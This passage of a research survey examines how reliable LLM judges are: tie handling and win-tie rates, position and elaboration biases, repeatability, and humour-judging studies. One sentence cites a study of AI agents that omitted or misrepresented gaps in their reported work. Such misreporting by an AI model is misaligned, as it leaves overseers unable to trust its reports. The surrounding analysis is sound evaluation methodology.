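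Two methods that both tie with a baseline may still differ from each other. For example, if a judge calls a tie whenever two replies differ by less than half a point, a reply worth 7.0 ties with replies worth 6.6 and 7.4, but the 7.4 reply beats the 6.6 one. A judge can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *TrustJudge* (2025) reduces such contradictions by using the probabilities behind the judge's verdict instead of the verdict alone. If the claim is that one method beats another, comparing them directly avoids these difficulties.

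### Reporting wins, ties and losses

The simplest remedy is to publish the shares of wins, ties and losses, so that readers can calculate whichever summary they prefer. Lin and Zhang print all three. Manoranjan and colleagues give the wins and losses for helpfulness, from which readers can work out the ties. *VC-Soup* (2026), which combines models trained for different values, also sorts GPT-4's verdicts into wins, ties and losses.

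Counting each tie as half a win gives a single score, $w + t/2$, which is 50% for two equal systems however often they tie. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) attributes this rule to the developers of Chatbot Arena, and *LaoBench* uses it too. Another option is to drop the ties and report wins as a share of decisive results.

| Comparison | Win | Tie | Loss | Win-tie rate | Ties as half | Ties dropped |
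|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Zhang's method against ARGS | 52.0% | 12.0% | 36.0% | 64.0% | 58.0% | 59.1% |
| Lin and Zhang's method against best-of-64 | 45.3% | 10.0% | 44.7% | 55.3% | 50.3% | 50.4% |
| "Assume no harm" against the original replies | 30.2% | 32.8% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 46.6% | 44.9% |

The top and bottom rows have nearly the same win-tie rate, but the method in one row won and the method in the other lost. The middle row is nearly a draw, with 68 wins, 15 ties and 67 losses. From those verdicts, Lin and Zhang could have reported a win-tie rate of 55.3%, and a defender of best-of-64 could have reported one of 54.7%.

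Dropping ties can make a tiny difference look large. Two wins, one loss and 97 ties become a win rate of 67%. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* finds that discarding ties gives a best-case estimate of how easily an evaluation can detect a difference. Counting each tie as half a win gives 50.5% in the same example, but this score cannot distinguish 100 ties from 50 wins and 50 losses. That distinction matters for harmlessness, because a method with 50 losses is worse on half of the prompts.

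None of these summaries records how much better the winning reply was. *Before the Action* (2026), a test of how well models form hypotheses, keeps some of that information by having the judge choose among five verdicts. A much better reply scores 1 point, a slightly better one 0.75, a tie 0.5, a slightly worse one 0.25, and a much worse one 0.

### Preference models with ties

The Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties because it divides all the probability between the two replies. Statisticians have extended it in two main ways, and both help explain what a win-tie rate measures.

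In the model that Rao and Kupper published in 1967, the judge perceives the difference in quality with some random error, and calls a tie if the perceived difference is smaller than a threshold $\eta$. (This threshold belongs to the judge and has nothing to do with the one on the constrained score.) If $\Delta$ is the true difference in quality between the method and its rival, then, as *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) writes the model,

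$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(\Delta - \eta), \qquad P(\text{win or tie}) = \sigma(\Delta + \eta)$$

The second formula gives the win-tie rate. It depends only on the sum of $\Delta$, which describes the methods, and $\eta$, which describes the judge. A win-tie rate of 65% corresponds to a sum of 0.62. The same rate could come from a method that is better by 0.62 and a judge that never calls ties, or from a method that is no better and a judge whose threshold is 0.62.

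The win rate and win-tie rate together give two equations, which can be solved for the quality difference and the judge's tie threshold. Lin and Zhang's results against ARGS give a difference of 0.33 and a threshold of 0.25. Their results against best-of-64 give a difference of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.20. The threshold was similar in both comparisons, and ties account for nearly all of the win-tie rate's excess over 50% against best-of-64.

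Davidson's model of 1970 starts from the relative frequencies of the three outcomes:

$$\text{win} : \text{tie} : \text{loss} = e^{\Delta/2} : \nu : e^{-\Delta/2}$$

A larger $\nu$ means more ties. The ratio of wins to losses is $e^{\Delta}$ for any $\nu$, so the model reduces to Bradley–Terry when ties are excluded. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) explains that Davidson wanted to keep this property, which follows from an axiom about rational choice and does not hold in the Rao–Kupper model. Davidson's model gives differences of 0.37 and 0.01 for Lin and Zhang's two comparisons, so the choice of model changes little here.

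Both models predict more ties between methods that are closer in quality, which agrees with the votes in Chatbot Arena. With only two methods, they mostly restate the three shares. They are more useful when a study has many methods and compares some pairs more often than others, because they place all the methods on one scale. *Before the Action* uses Davidson's model for its ranking. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) ranks language models with Davidson's model and also with Bradley–Terry, counting a tie as half a win for each side.

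If every pair has met equally often, the simple count is enough for a ranking. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) notes that Davidson's model then produces the same order as giving two points for a win, one for a tie and none for a loss, which is the half-point rule with every score doubled. No similar result supports the win-tie rate, which would give a tie the same two points as a win.

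No set of scores on a single scale can reproduce the judge's preferences if they are circular. And if researchers change the judge's instructions between comparisons, the tie parameter also changes, so one value doesn't fit the whole study.

### When a tie is a success

Counting ties as successes makes sense if the claim is that a property has not got worse. A reply that is as harmless as before is consistent with that claim, and only losses count against it. The win-tie rate is 1 minus the loss rate, so it measures how often replies did not get worse.

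Manoranjan and colleagues use ties this way. Besides judging helpfulness, their judge looked for the more harmful reply in each pair. On the set of 939 sensitive prompts, the rewritten replies tied with the originals at least 99.5% of the time for six of the seven models, so the judge found at most one reply in 200 more harmful than before. This supports their conclusion that the gains in helpfulness did not reduce safety, provided that the judge can recognise the harms in question, since a judge that missed them would also report ties.

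Such a test, which medical researchers call a non-inferiority test, needs a limit on losses that is set in advance and strict enough for the property being tested. Requiring a win-tie rate of 50% would be far too weak, because a method could pass while making half of all replies more harmful. Even if none of 300 replies is worse, the true loss rate could still be as high as 1%, which may be too high when a loss is a set of instructions for a weapon.

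A tie is a relative result, like SITAlign's 50% target, so it doesn't show that either reply is good enough. Manoranjan and colleagues therefore also ran safety tests that assess each reply on its own.

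## How stable and unbiased model judges are

A full count of wins, ties and losses is reliable only if the judge's verdicts are. Researchers who use a language model as a judge usually rely on a 2023 claim that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with one another.

### Where the 80% came from

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, collected answers to 80 two-part questions from six models, from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged pairs in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as a tie.

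With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a human vote 85% of the time, and two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Excluding ties removed about a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%, where guessing would give 33%. GPT-4 was therefore about as good a substitute for one person as another person would be, which is a weaker claim than "over 80%" suggests.

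With ties excluded, agreement also rose with the gap between the two models, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. Zheng and colleagues note that they tested helpfulness and largely neglected safety.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 newer judges, including leading models from early 2026, on the same benchmark, MT-Bench. Again excluding ties, the judges' agreement with people ranged from 79% to 85%, so the best only matched GPT-4's figure from 2023. This is probably because people disagree with each other too much for any judge to do much better. Judges have clearly improved on JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 67% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, from 2026, was right 96% of the time.

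Norman and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects the observed agreement $p_o$ for the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

One study found a kappa of only 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench and concluded that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges discriminate. Correcting for chance probably explains only part of the gap between raw agreement and kappa. With two equally common outcomes, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. A kappa of 0.51 fits 67% agreement on three equally common outcomes, which is almost exactly the agreement Zheng and colleagues found with ties included. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from including ties.

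### Swapping the two replies

A judge that compares quality should prefer the same reply whichever comes first. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested this with summaries that four models wrote of 200 newspaper articles. They kept the summaries similar in length and had four judges choose between them in both orders, with no option to call a tie. They also varied whether the article came before or after the summaries, and repeated some prompts unchanged to measure random variation.

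| Judge | Released | Reversed by swapping, article first | Reversed by swapping, summaries first | Changed on identical repeat, summaries first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 28% | 46% | 2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2025 | 27% | 49% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 2025 | 25% | 24% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 53% | 33% | 4% |

If order had no effect, swapping it would change a verdict about as often as repeating the prompt does, so noise could explain more than half of the reversals for GPT-OSS-120b but hardly any for GPT-4o-mini.

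The direction of the bias depended on whether the article came before or after the summaries. In seven of the eight combinations, judges favoured the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1 mostly favoured the first summary when the article came first, and the second when the article came last.

Opposite biases can also cancel out in the overall average. With the summaries first, GPT-OSS-120b chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 11% of pairs, and whichever came second in both orders for 12%. Overall, it picked the first summary 49.5% of the time, so that share alone would make it look unbiased.

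Norman and colleagues used that share to measure position bias. Among models released in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4 points from an even split and GPT-5.4 was 8.3 points from one. These figures show which judges favour one position, but not how often they reverse a verdict.

A judge that shows little position bias on one task can show much more on another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only 1.5 points away from an even split on MT-Bench. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had fifteen judges compare short factual answers and fitted a Bradley–Terry model with an extra term for position. The fitted term implies that Sonnet 4.6 would pick the first of two equally good answers about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 4.8 gave nearly the same result, though from a single set of 30 answers. One plausible explanation is that position matters mainly when the answers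 are close in quality, and that MT-Bench has more pairs with an obvious winner.

Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, had almost no position bias in the same study. But in *BayesJudge* (2026), which used a different set of summaries, the model chose the second summary in both orders 794 times and the first in both orders once. Researchers therefore have to measure order effects with their own prompt and replies. *LLMAdBench* (2026) did this for replies containing advertisements. Swapping the order of the replies produced inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average across eight judges, and at least 24% of the time for every judge.

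### Asking the same judge twice

Model judges can give different verdicts on identical input even at temperature 0, a setting that should make them choose the most likely token every time. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on identical input at temperature 0. The share of verdicts that flipped ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 9.7% for the least stable judge.

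Gemini 2.5 Pro, the main judge in the study, had a flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 user prompts. Among comparisons where its verdict changed at all, the flip rate was about 40%, which implies that its verdict changed on roughly one comparison in eight and stayed the same on the rest.

A judge's verdicts depend on its instructions as well as on the model. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) compared several judge set-ups on Arena-Hard and found that they disagreed with themselves across repeat runs on 2.0% to 21.2% of prompts. Changing the judging instructions also changed verdicts, but repeat noise was equivalent to at least three quarters of those changes. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges and found that rephrasing a request reduced agreement on all four of its tasks, even after allowing for how often each judge disagreed with itself.

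Newer judges can be very repeatable on a well-defined task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 classified whether AI agents had admitted, omitted or misrepresented gaps in their work. It gave the same answer all eight times on 91% of the reports. This repeatability may not carry over to choosing between two similar replies, where the categories are less definite.

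*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much repetition helps with older judges. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times, at the default temperature and in random order. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority, which includes order effects as well as noise. It took three votes to match the 50-vote majority 90% of the time, and 11 to match it 95% of the time. On the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90% took 15 votes.

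Repeating a judgement does not remove a consistent bias, since a judge that always picked the second reply would be perfectly repeatable and useless. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most repeatable judge in Ayyagari's study, but in *BayesJudge* it chose the second summary 794 times to one.

### Length and elaboration

Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias by taking 23 answers that contained lists and adding a reworded copy of each list. GPT-4 preferred the longer answer 9% of the time, while GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred it 91% of the time.

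Xu and colleagues tested a kind of padding that is harder to spot than plain filler. They built answers from true and false statements, so that they knew the quality of each answer, then added authoritative-sounding but empty clauses to some of them. When the content was equal, GPT-4o-mini chose the answer with the added clauses every time, although it marked answers down for plain filler.

| Judge | Fitted bias towards elaboration | Chance that an elaborated answer beats an equally good plain one |
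|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.78 | 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.98 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.46 | 61% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.14 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.05 | 51% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.50 | 38% |

The last column is calculated from the fitted model, which evidently understates the effect for GPT-4o-mini. Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias is strong in cheap judges and absent in frontier ones. "Absent" is a little too strong for Sonnet 4.6, and the results for frontier judges come from only one to three sets of answers per judge. Still, those judges nearly always found the five best answers in a set of 30, while GPT-4o-mini found fewer than three of them on average.

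Comparisons alone cannot separate a judge's bias from quality, because the longer replies a judge often prefers may also be better. Subtracting a constant from the quality of every long reply and adding it to the bias leaves all the predicted verdicts unchanged. Xu and colleagues could interpret their figures as bias only because they had built the answers themselves. On a set of real summaries, people also preferred longer ones, and correcting the judge for length made its choices worse.

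The same ambiguity affects the summaries of newspaper articles. Before Zarei and colleagues controlled length, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons, and winning summaries were on average 13 to 14 words longer than losing ones. After they controlled it, the longer summary won 57%. Some of that drop may reflect facts that the shorter summaries left out.

Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between reply length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, including GPT-4o-mini. But GPT-4o-mini strongly favoured elaboration in the controlled test, so a low correlation on ordinary replies doesn't rule out a bias towards replies that merely sound more substantial.

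### When removing a bias hides real differences

A common remedy is to tell the judge to ignore style. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* tested the drawbacks of this instruction with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, all newer than most of the judges described so far. It examined bias towards answers that display their sources. When two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations 86% of the time.

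The researchers also built 100 pairs in which both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the one with citations left out part of the reasoning. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. The model judges then compared the answers under increasingly strict instructions to disregard citations.

The instructions removed the bias, but they also produced ties where people saw a difference. Under the strictest version, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer only 2% of the time, and the other two judges chose it 11% to 15% of the time. That version explicitly required ties, so these low rates are partly by design. But even under a milder version, which told the judge to put correctness first, Claude declared a tie 28.5% of the time and DeepSeek 21%. All three judges remained at least 93% accurate when one of the answers was plainly wrong, so a test on easy pairs would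 have missed the problem.

A two-step procedure avoided most of this bias. The judge first rewrote each answer as a plain record of its conclusion and reasoning, without the citations, and then compared the two records. The complete answer won at least 97% of the time with all three judges, but the procedure cost more than five times as much. The judge may partly evaluate the answers in the first step, because it notes any missing support in the record.

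A win-tie rate counts ties as successes, so a stricter instruction could raise a method's score by making the judge less able to detect the method's faults.

### Random order or both orders?

In the usual protocol, the judge sees each pair of replies once, in random order. Suppose a judge compares methods A and B on 300 prompts. On 150, it picks whichever reply comes first. On the other 150, it prefers A's reply 90 times and B's 60 times, regardless of order.

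With random order, A wins half of the 150 order-driven comparisons on average, for a total of 165 wins, or 55%. The position bias favours neither method on average, but it shrinks A's lead, which was 60% to 40% where the judge had a real preference. It also adds noise. Those 150 results are decided by chance, so running the judge again on the same replies could easily give A anything from 51% to 59%.

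If the judge compares every pair in both orders, the 150 order-driven comparisons each give one win to A and one to B. Counting each as half a win gives exactly 55%, with no random variation from the choice of order. The researcher also learns that the judge had no stable preference on half of the prompts, which a single pass cannot reveal.

Judging each pair of replies in both orders takes twice as many calls to the judge. With 600 calls, a researcher could judge 300 prompts in both orders or 600 prompts once each, and both designs would have a margin of error of about plus or minus four points. But the 600-prompt design needs 300 more replies from each method. SITAlign generates nearly 1,000 tokens for each one the user sees, so calling the judge a second time takes much less computation than generating another reply.

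Verdicts that stay the same when the two passages are swapped are also more accurate. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, the judges had to choose a passage each time, so a "tie" meant that a judge chose differently in the two orders. On one set of search results, a small Qwen model chose the better passage in both orders for 51% of pairs and the worse one for 4%, and changed its choice for the other 45%. A single verdict in random order would have been right about 73% of the time, whereas the verdicts that stayed the same were right 93% of the time.

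Contradictory verdicts should not count as full successes. If they did, and verdicts reversed on 24% to 53% of pairs, two equally good methods would each have a win-tie rate of 62% to 77%.

Zarei and colleagues reduced inconsistency further by letting judges call ties and having them write an analysis of each summary before comparing the two on specific criteria. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two presentation orders by 44% to 65%. However, the judges then named a consistent winner in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, because they mostly called ties. Allowing ties without the written analysis often increased inconsistency.

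### When rankings are right and verdicts are not

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that researchers worry too much about inconsistent verdicts. In a Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict on two texts whose scores differ by $\Delta$ changes the log-likelihood by $|\Delta|$. If the scores differ by 0.1, the better text should win only 52% of the time, so a reversal is unsurprising and barely affects the ranking. If they differ by 3, it should win 95% of the time, so a reversal is a serious error.

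Most inconsistency occurs in close pairs, where it does little harm to a ranking. Brocai and Becker had six small judge models compare 200 school texts that teachers had rated for readability. The table gives results for four of the judges. "Close" pairs are the quarter with the smallest differences in the teachers' ratings, and "far" pairs are the quarter with the largest.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders, all pairs | Close pairs | Far pairs | Correlation with teachers' ranking |
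|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 57% | 96% | 0.83 |

Gemma-3-4B gave contradictory judgements on most pairs, yet ranked the texts almost as well as GPT-5.4-nano. Across both collections, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with consistency on far pairs and 0.56 with consistency on all pairs. With only 12 results, the 0.56 correlation could be due to chance.

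The four judges in Zarei and colleagues' study ranked the summarising models in a broadly similar order, but their agreement on individual pairs was only fair to moderate (kappa of 0.29 to 0.52). In Ayyagari's study, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked the same models highest in all ten runs, and no model beat the baseline in some runs and lost to it in others.

Differences between closely ranked models were less certain. With the same judge, four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to establish, mainly because the benchmarks had too few prompts. Switching judges also changed the results more than rerunning the same judge. Of 15 orderings Ayyagari expected, 12 held in every run with Gemini, but only 8 held with every judge.

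### Two decoding methods on the same model

Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more when the systems are closely matched. Two decoding methods, such as ARGS and top-k sampling, are often closely matched because the same model writes both replies. For the same reason, a judge's bias towards a particular model's style should affect both replies about equally. But many of the comparisons will be close, and there may be few easy ones to decide the result.

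In a similar test, Zheng and colleagues sampled two answers from GPT-3.5 to each question and had GPT-4 compare them in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts for only 65% of pairs. It favoured whichever answer came first in 30% of pairs and whichever came second in 5%. The ARGS and SITAlign papers both used GPT-4 as the judge. Steering changes replies more than resampling does, so GPT-4 may have been more consistent there, but nobody seems to have checked. The better results for 2026 models don't make those earlier verdicts more reliable.

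If the order is random, noise and order effects mostly make a real difference between two methods harder to see, but a consistent advantage will still show with enough prompts. A bias towards elaborate replies is more dangerous because it can create an advantage that doesn't exist. Brocai and Becker would rate a judge highly if it got the far pairs right and used length to decide the close ones. That is reasonable for ranking very different systems, but if two methods' replies are nearly always close, length could decide the whole comparison.

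In SITAlign's published example, its reply is more than three times as long as MOD's. If that difference is typical, part of SITAlign's helpfulness gain could come from a bias in GPT-4 towards longer replies, which neither swapping the order of the replies nor repeating the judgement would reveal.

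## Judging humour, and telling two properties apart

The best-known figures for agreement between model judges and people come from tests of helpfulness. Humour is harder to judge, because people often disagree about which of two jokes is funnier. When a method is meant to raise helpfulness while keeping humour or harmlessness above a threshold, the judge also has to score the two properties separately. If one rating influences the other, the scores can hide the trade-off that the experiment is supposed to measure.

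### How often people agree about a joke

In *HumorGen*, Ajayi and Mitra (2026) trained a small model to write jokes and used Llama 3.3 70B to rank them against other models' jokes. To check the judge, they had three students compare 60 pairs of jokes about news headlines without knowing which models had written them. All three students picked the same joke in 31.7% of the pairs. The judge agreed with the majority in 58.3% of the pairs and with 52.4% of the individual votes.

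The 31.7% counts only unanimous pairs, so it can't be compared directly with the 58.3%. Three people choosing at random would be unanimous on 25% of pairs, or about 15 of the 60, so the 19 unanimous pairs are weak evidence that the students shared any preference. With 60 pairs, the 95% range for the judge's result is about 46% to 71%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing, although the paper calls the result "well above chance".

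Low agreement between people limits how well any judge can do. If three people are unanimous on 31.7% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, any two of them agree on about 54% of pairs. Now suppose that a share $s$ of people prefer the more popular joke in each pair. Two people chosen at random then agree with probability

$$s^2 + (1-s)^2$$

Setting this to 0.54 gives $s = 0.65$. A perfect judge, which always picked the more popular joke, would agree with a randomly chosen person only 65% of the time. It would match the majority of three people only about 72% of the time, because such a small sample often favours the less popular joke. If $s$ varies between pairs, both ceilings are lower. So 58.3% is less poor when compared with 72% rather than 100%.

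This limit helps explain the judge's errors but doesn't make its verdicts more useful. Suppose people would find a method's replies less funny than the baseline's on 70% of prompts. A judge that picks the funnier reply 58% of the time would still prefer the method's reply on 47% of prompts, instead of 30%. If a tenth of the comparisons ended in ties, the win-tie rate would be about 52%, enough to pass the 50% criterion that the SITAlign paper used for humour. GPT-4, the judge in that paper, may be better at this than Llama, but the paper had no human ratings to check it against.

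### A measure of agreement that coin tosses could match

A second study by the same researchers seems more encouraging. Ajayi and Mitra (2026), in *HumorRank*, had three people and two model judges compare 90 pairs of jokes. They report Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement should give 0.

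| Who is compared | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Two people | 0.33 to 0.45 |
| One person and the Llama judge | 0.43 to 0.46 |
| The Llama and Qwen judges | 0.51 |

On these figures, the Llama judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. But the figures depend on the researchers' choice to record each vote as the name of the model whose joke won. With nine models, two labels drawn at random seldom match, so the expected disagreement is high. Each vote is between only two jokes, though, so two people choosing at random between the same pair would agree half the time.

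By a rough calculation that is not in the paper, voters who tossed coins would get an alpha of about 0.44 instead of 0. This assumes that the nine models win equally often, which makes $D_e$ equal to 8/9, while the coin tosses make $D_o$ equal to 1/2. Ties, which the voters could also choose, would lower alpha somewhat. The human results of 0.33 to 0.45 therefore don't show that the three people agreed more often than chance.

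Ajayi and Mitra's *HumorGen* has the same problem. It reports an alpha of 0.41 for the judge and the students together and calls this moderate agreement. But if each vote is recorded as a choice between two jokes, the paper's agreement rates imply an alpha of only about 0.07. The published value fits much better if each vote is recorded as the name of the winning model, but random votes on those 60 pairs would then give an alpha of about 0.38.

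*HumorRank* also finds no significant difference between human–human and human–judge agreement. That is what one would expect if both were close to chance.

These were difficult pairs, in which both jokes were meant to be funny. The judges may still be able to tell good joke writers from bad ones. Over the full tournament of 25,200 comparisons, the Llama and Qwen judges chose the same joke 82.9% of the time and agreed on the top two and bottom two models. Two versions of one model steered in different ways are more likely to produce difficult pairs.

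### Models agree with one another more than with people

Agreement between judges can also come from a preference that people don't share. Fettach, Bied and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cards Against LLMs* with an online version of Cards Against Humanity, a party game in which players complete a sentence with the funniest of several often crude cards. They gave five models (Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4) the same choices as in 4,947 rounds where a person had picked from ten cards. Each model played every round twice, with the cards in a different order each time.

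| Comparison | Same card chosen |
|---|---|
| Random choice and a person | 10% |
| A model and a person | 13% to 18% |
| Most popular card and a person | 19% |
| Two different models | 21% to 45% |
| The same model, cards reordered | 50% to 63% |

Two models chose the same card more often than any model matched the human player. This could happen even if models and people had the same sense of humour. If everyone ranked the cards the same way, but people sometimes chose on a whim while models nearly always took the top card, the models would agree with one another much more than with people. Fettach and colleagues could not measure how often two people would agree, because the data include only one player per round.

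A simple rule that picks the card with the best record in other games, without reading the sentence it completes, matched people's choices 19% of the time. All five models did worse. People's choices therefore contain a pattern that the models miss, even if much of the remaining disagreement comes from individual taste.

Four of the five models chose jokes about the body in 31% to 40% of rounds, compared with 21% for people. All five chose fewer cards about politics or identity than people did. Some models also favoured certain positions, with DeepSeek preferring the third card and Grok the last. A statistical model that used only a card's topic and position, and not the sentence the card was supposed to complete, predicted Grok's choice in 36% of rounds.

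Averaging verdicts from a panel of model judges reduces random noise but does not remove a bias the judges share, such as overrating crude jokes.

A model may also prefer its own jokes. In Ajayi and Mitra's *HumorRank*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged their own jokes the winner in 87.5% of comparisons on five headlines. For GPT-5, this is weak evidence of self-preference, because the Llama judge also gave it a win rate of 84% on the larger set of headlines. The evidence is stronger for Gemini, whose win rate was only 63% with the Llama judge. This bias should matter less when one model writes both replies, as in most tests of steering methods.

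### Funny answers to the wrong question

A study of *oogiri*, a Japanese comedy game in which players give a funny answer to a set topic, shows that human disagreement can't explain all of the judges' errors. In *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor*, Sakabe, Kim and colleagues (2025) took 200 topics from two websites where users vote on the answers. For each topic, they selected the human answers that got the most votes, an average number of votes and the fewest votes. They added model-written answers, a deliberately serious answer, and a popular answer to a different topic. Four people rated each answer from 0 to 4 for funniness, and three models rated the same answers.

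| Answer | People | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, most votes | 2.56 | 2.64 | 3.36 | 2.78 |
| Human, average votes | 1.91 | 2.60 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Human, fewest votes | 1.23 | 2.46 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.80 | 2.95 | 3.35 | 2.89 |
| Popular answer to another topic | 0.68 | 2.41 | 3.29 | 2.18 |
| Deliberately serious | 0.98 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

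The raters put the human answers in the same order as the website voters had, with wide gaps between the groups of answers. So although individuals disagree about a joke, the average ratings of two groups of people can agree well. The models' ratings barely differed between the best human answers and the worst. Across all answers, human ratings of funniness correlated with the models' ratings at 0.27 for Claude, 0.22 for GPT-4.1 and 0.17 for Gemini.

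The fifth row is the most worrying for a test of helpful replies. People saw that an answer to another topic made no sense and rated it lowest of all, but Gemini rated it about as funny as the best answers to the actual topic. A judge like this could give high marks for humour to laundry advice that ends with an unrelated joke.

All three models rated the serious answers well below the rest. They were much better at telling whether an answer was meant to be funny than whether it was funny. That may be enough if the humour threshold requires only an attempt at a joke, but not if people are supposed to enjoy the joke.

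Sakabe and colleagues suggest that people and models judge humour by different criteria. People's funniness ratings most closely followed how relatable they found an answer, while the models' ratings followed its novelty. A model might therefore rate an off-topic answer as funny because it is novel.

Models don't always do worse than people. In *From Punchlines to Predictions*, Romanowski, Valois and Fukui (2025) had models and people pick out the funny lines in transcripts of 51 stand-up performances, then compared their choices with the lines that had made the live audience laugh. The best models scored about 51% and people 41%. These scores measure how closely the chosen lines matched the ones that drew laughs, not the share of jokes found. The task was probably hard for everyone because a transcript leaves out the comedian's timing and voice. A reader's amusement is therefore only a rough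 guide to an audience's, and "agreement with people" depends on which people and what they were doing when they laughed.

### Two prompts, two different questions

The prompts in these studies also ask for different judgements. Fettach and colleagues tell the model that it is playing a game in which profanity and political incorrectness are acceptable, and that it must "choose the single funniest white card" from ten and reply with that card alone. Sakabe and colleagues show the model one answer at a time and ask for scores from 0 to 4 for originality, clarity, relevance, intellect, relatability and overall funniness. The prompt explains the scores for the first five in some detail, but for funniness it defines only 0 as not funny at all, 2 as somewhat funny and 4 as very funny.

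| | Card prompt | Oogiri prompt |
|---|---|---|
| What the model compares | Ten cards with each other | One answer with a scale |
| If nothing is funny | It still has to pick a winner | It can give every answer 0 |
| Offensive jokes | Explicitly allowed | Not mentioned |
| Other qualities | Not requested | Five further scores |

A crude joke could win under the first prompt and get a middling score under the second, and the two results would be consistent. Neither prompt covers whether a joke belongs in a helpful reply. The judge in *Beyond Compromise* applies a different criterion, penalising a lack of humour only where humour is welcome. A result described as "the judge found it funnier" is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt, as with SITAlign's humour results.

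A threshold seems to need the second kind of prompt, because "funny enough" describes a single reply. But models are bad at scoring jokes on an absolute scale. In tests for *HumorRank*, Ajayi and Mitra asked a judge to score jokes from 1 to 20, and 82.7% of the scores fell between 13 and 16. They switched to comparing jokes in pairs, but their first pairwise prompt, which encouraged long reasoning, produced ties about 62% of the time, so two equally funny methods would each have had a win-tie rate of 81%. A stricter prompt reduced the ties, but a comparison can only show which joke is funnier, and both may still fall below the threshold.

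Romanowski and colleagues asked models for the funniest punchlines in one prompt, and in another for the jokes that probably made the audience laugh. The second prompt requires the model to predict other people's reactions instead of giving its own opinion. That is arguably the better question for judging a product that many people will use, but changing the wording didn't lift any leading model above about 51%.

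### When one rating follows the other

Harmlessness is usually easier to define than humour, but a judge may still fail to separate it from helpfulness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* tested whether its two kinds of evaluator could tell these properties apart. One was GPT-4o-mini, which rated each property from 1 to 10, and the other was the dedicated reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project.

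Across all methods and multipliers, the correlation between the two ratings was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for the dedicated models. Squaring these correlations shows that a linear relationship with one rating accounts for 53% of the variation in the other for GPT-4o-mini and 2% for the dedicated models.

A judge that mixes the two properties can miss a real trade-off. Let $h$ be a reply's true helpfulness and $s$ its true harmlessness, and suppose the judge reports

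$$\tilde h = (1-m)\,h + m\,s, \qquad \tilde s = (1-m)\,s + m\,h$$

where $m$ is the amount of mixing. If a larger multiplier makes replies one point safer and one point less helpful, each reported rating changes by only $1-2m$ points. With $m = 0.3$, the judge reports changes of 0.4 points. With $m = 0.5$, it reports no change at all.

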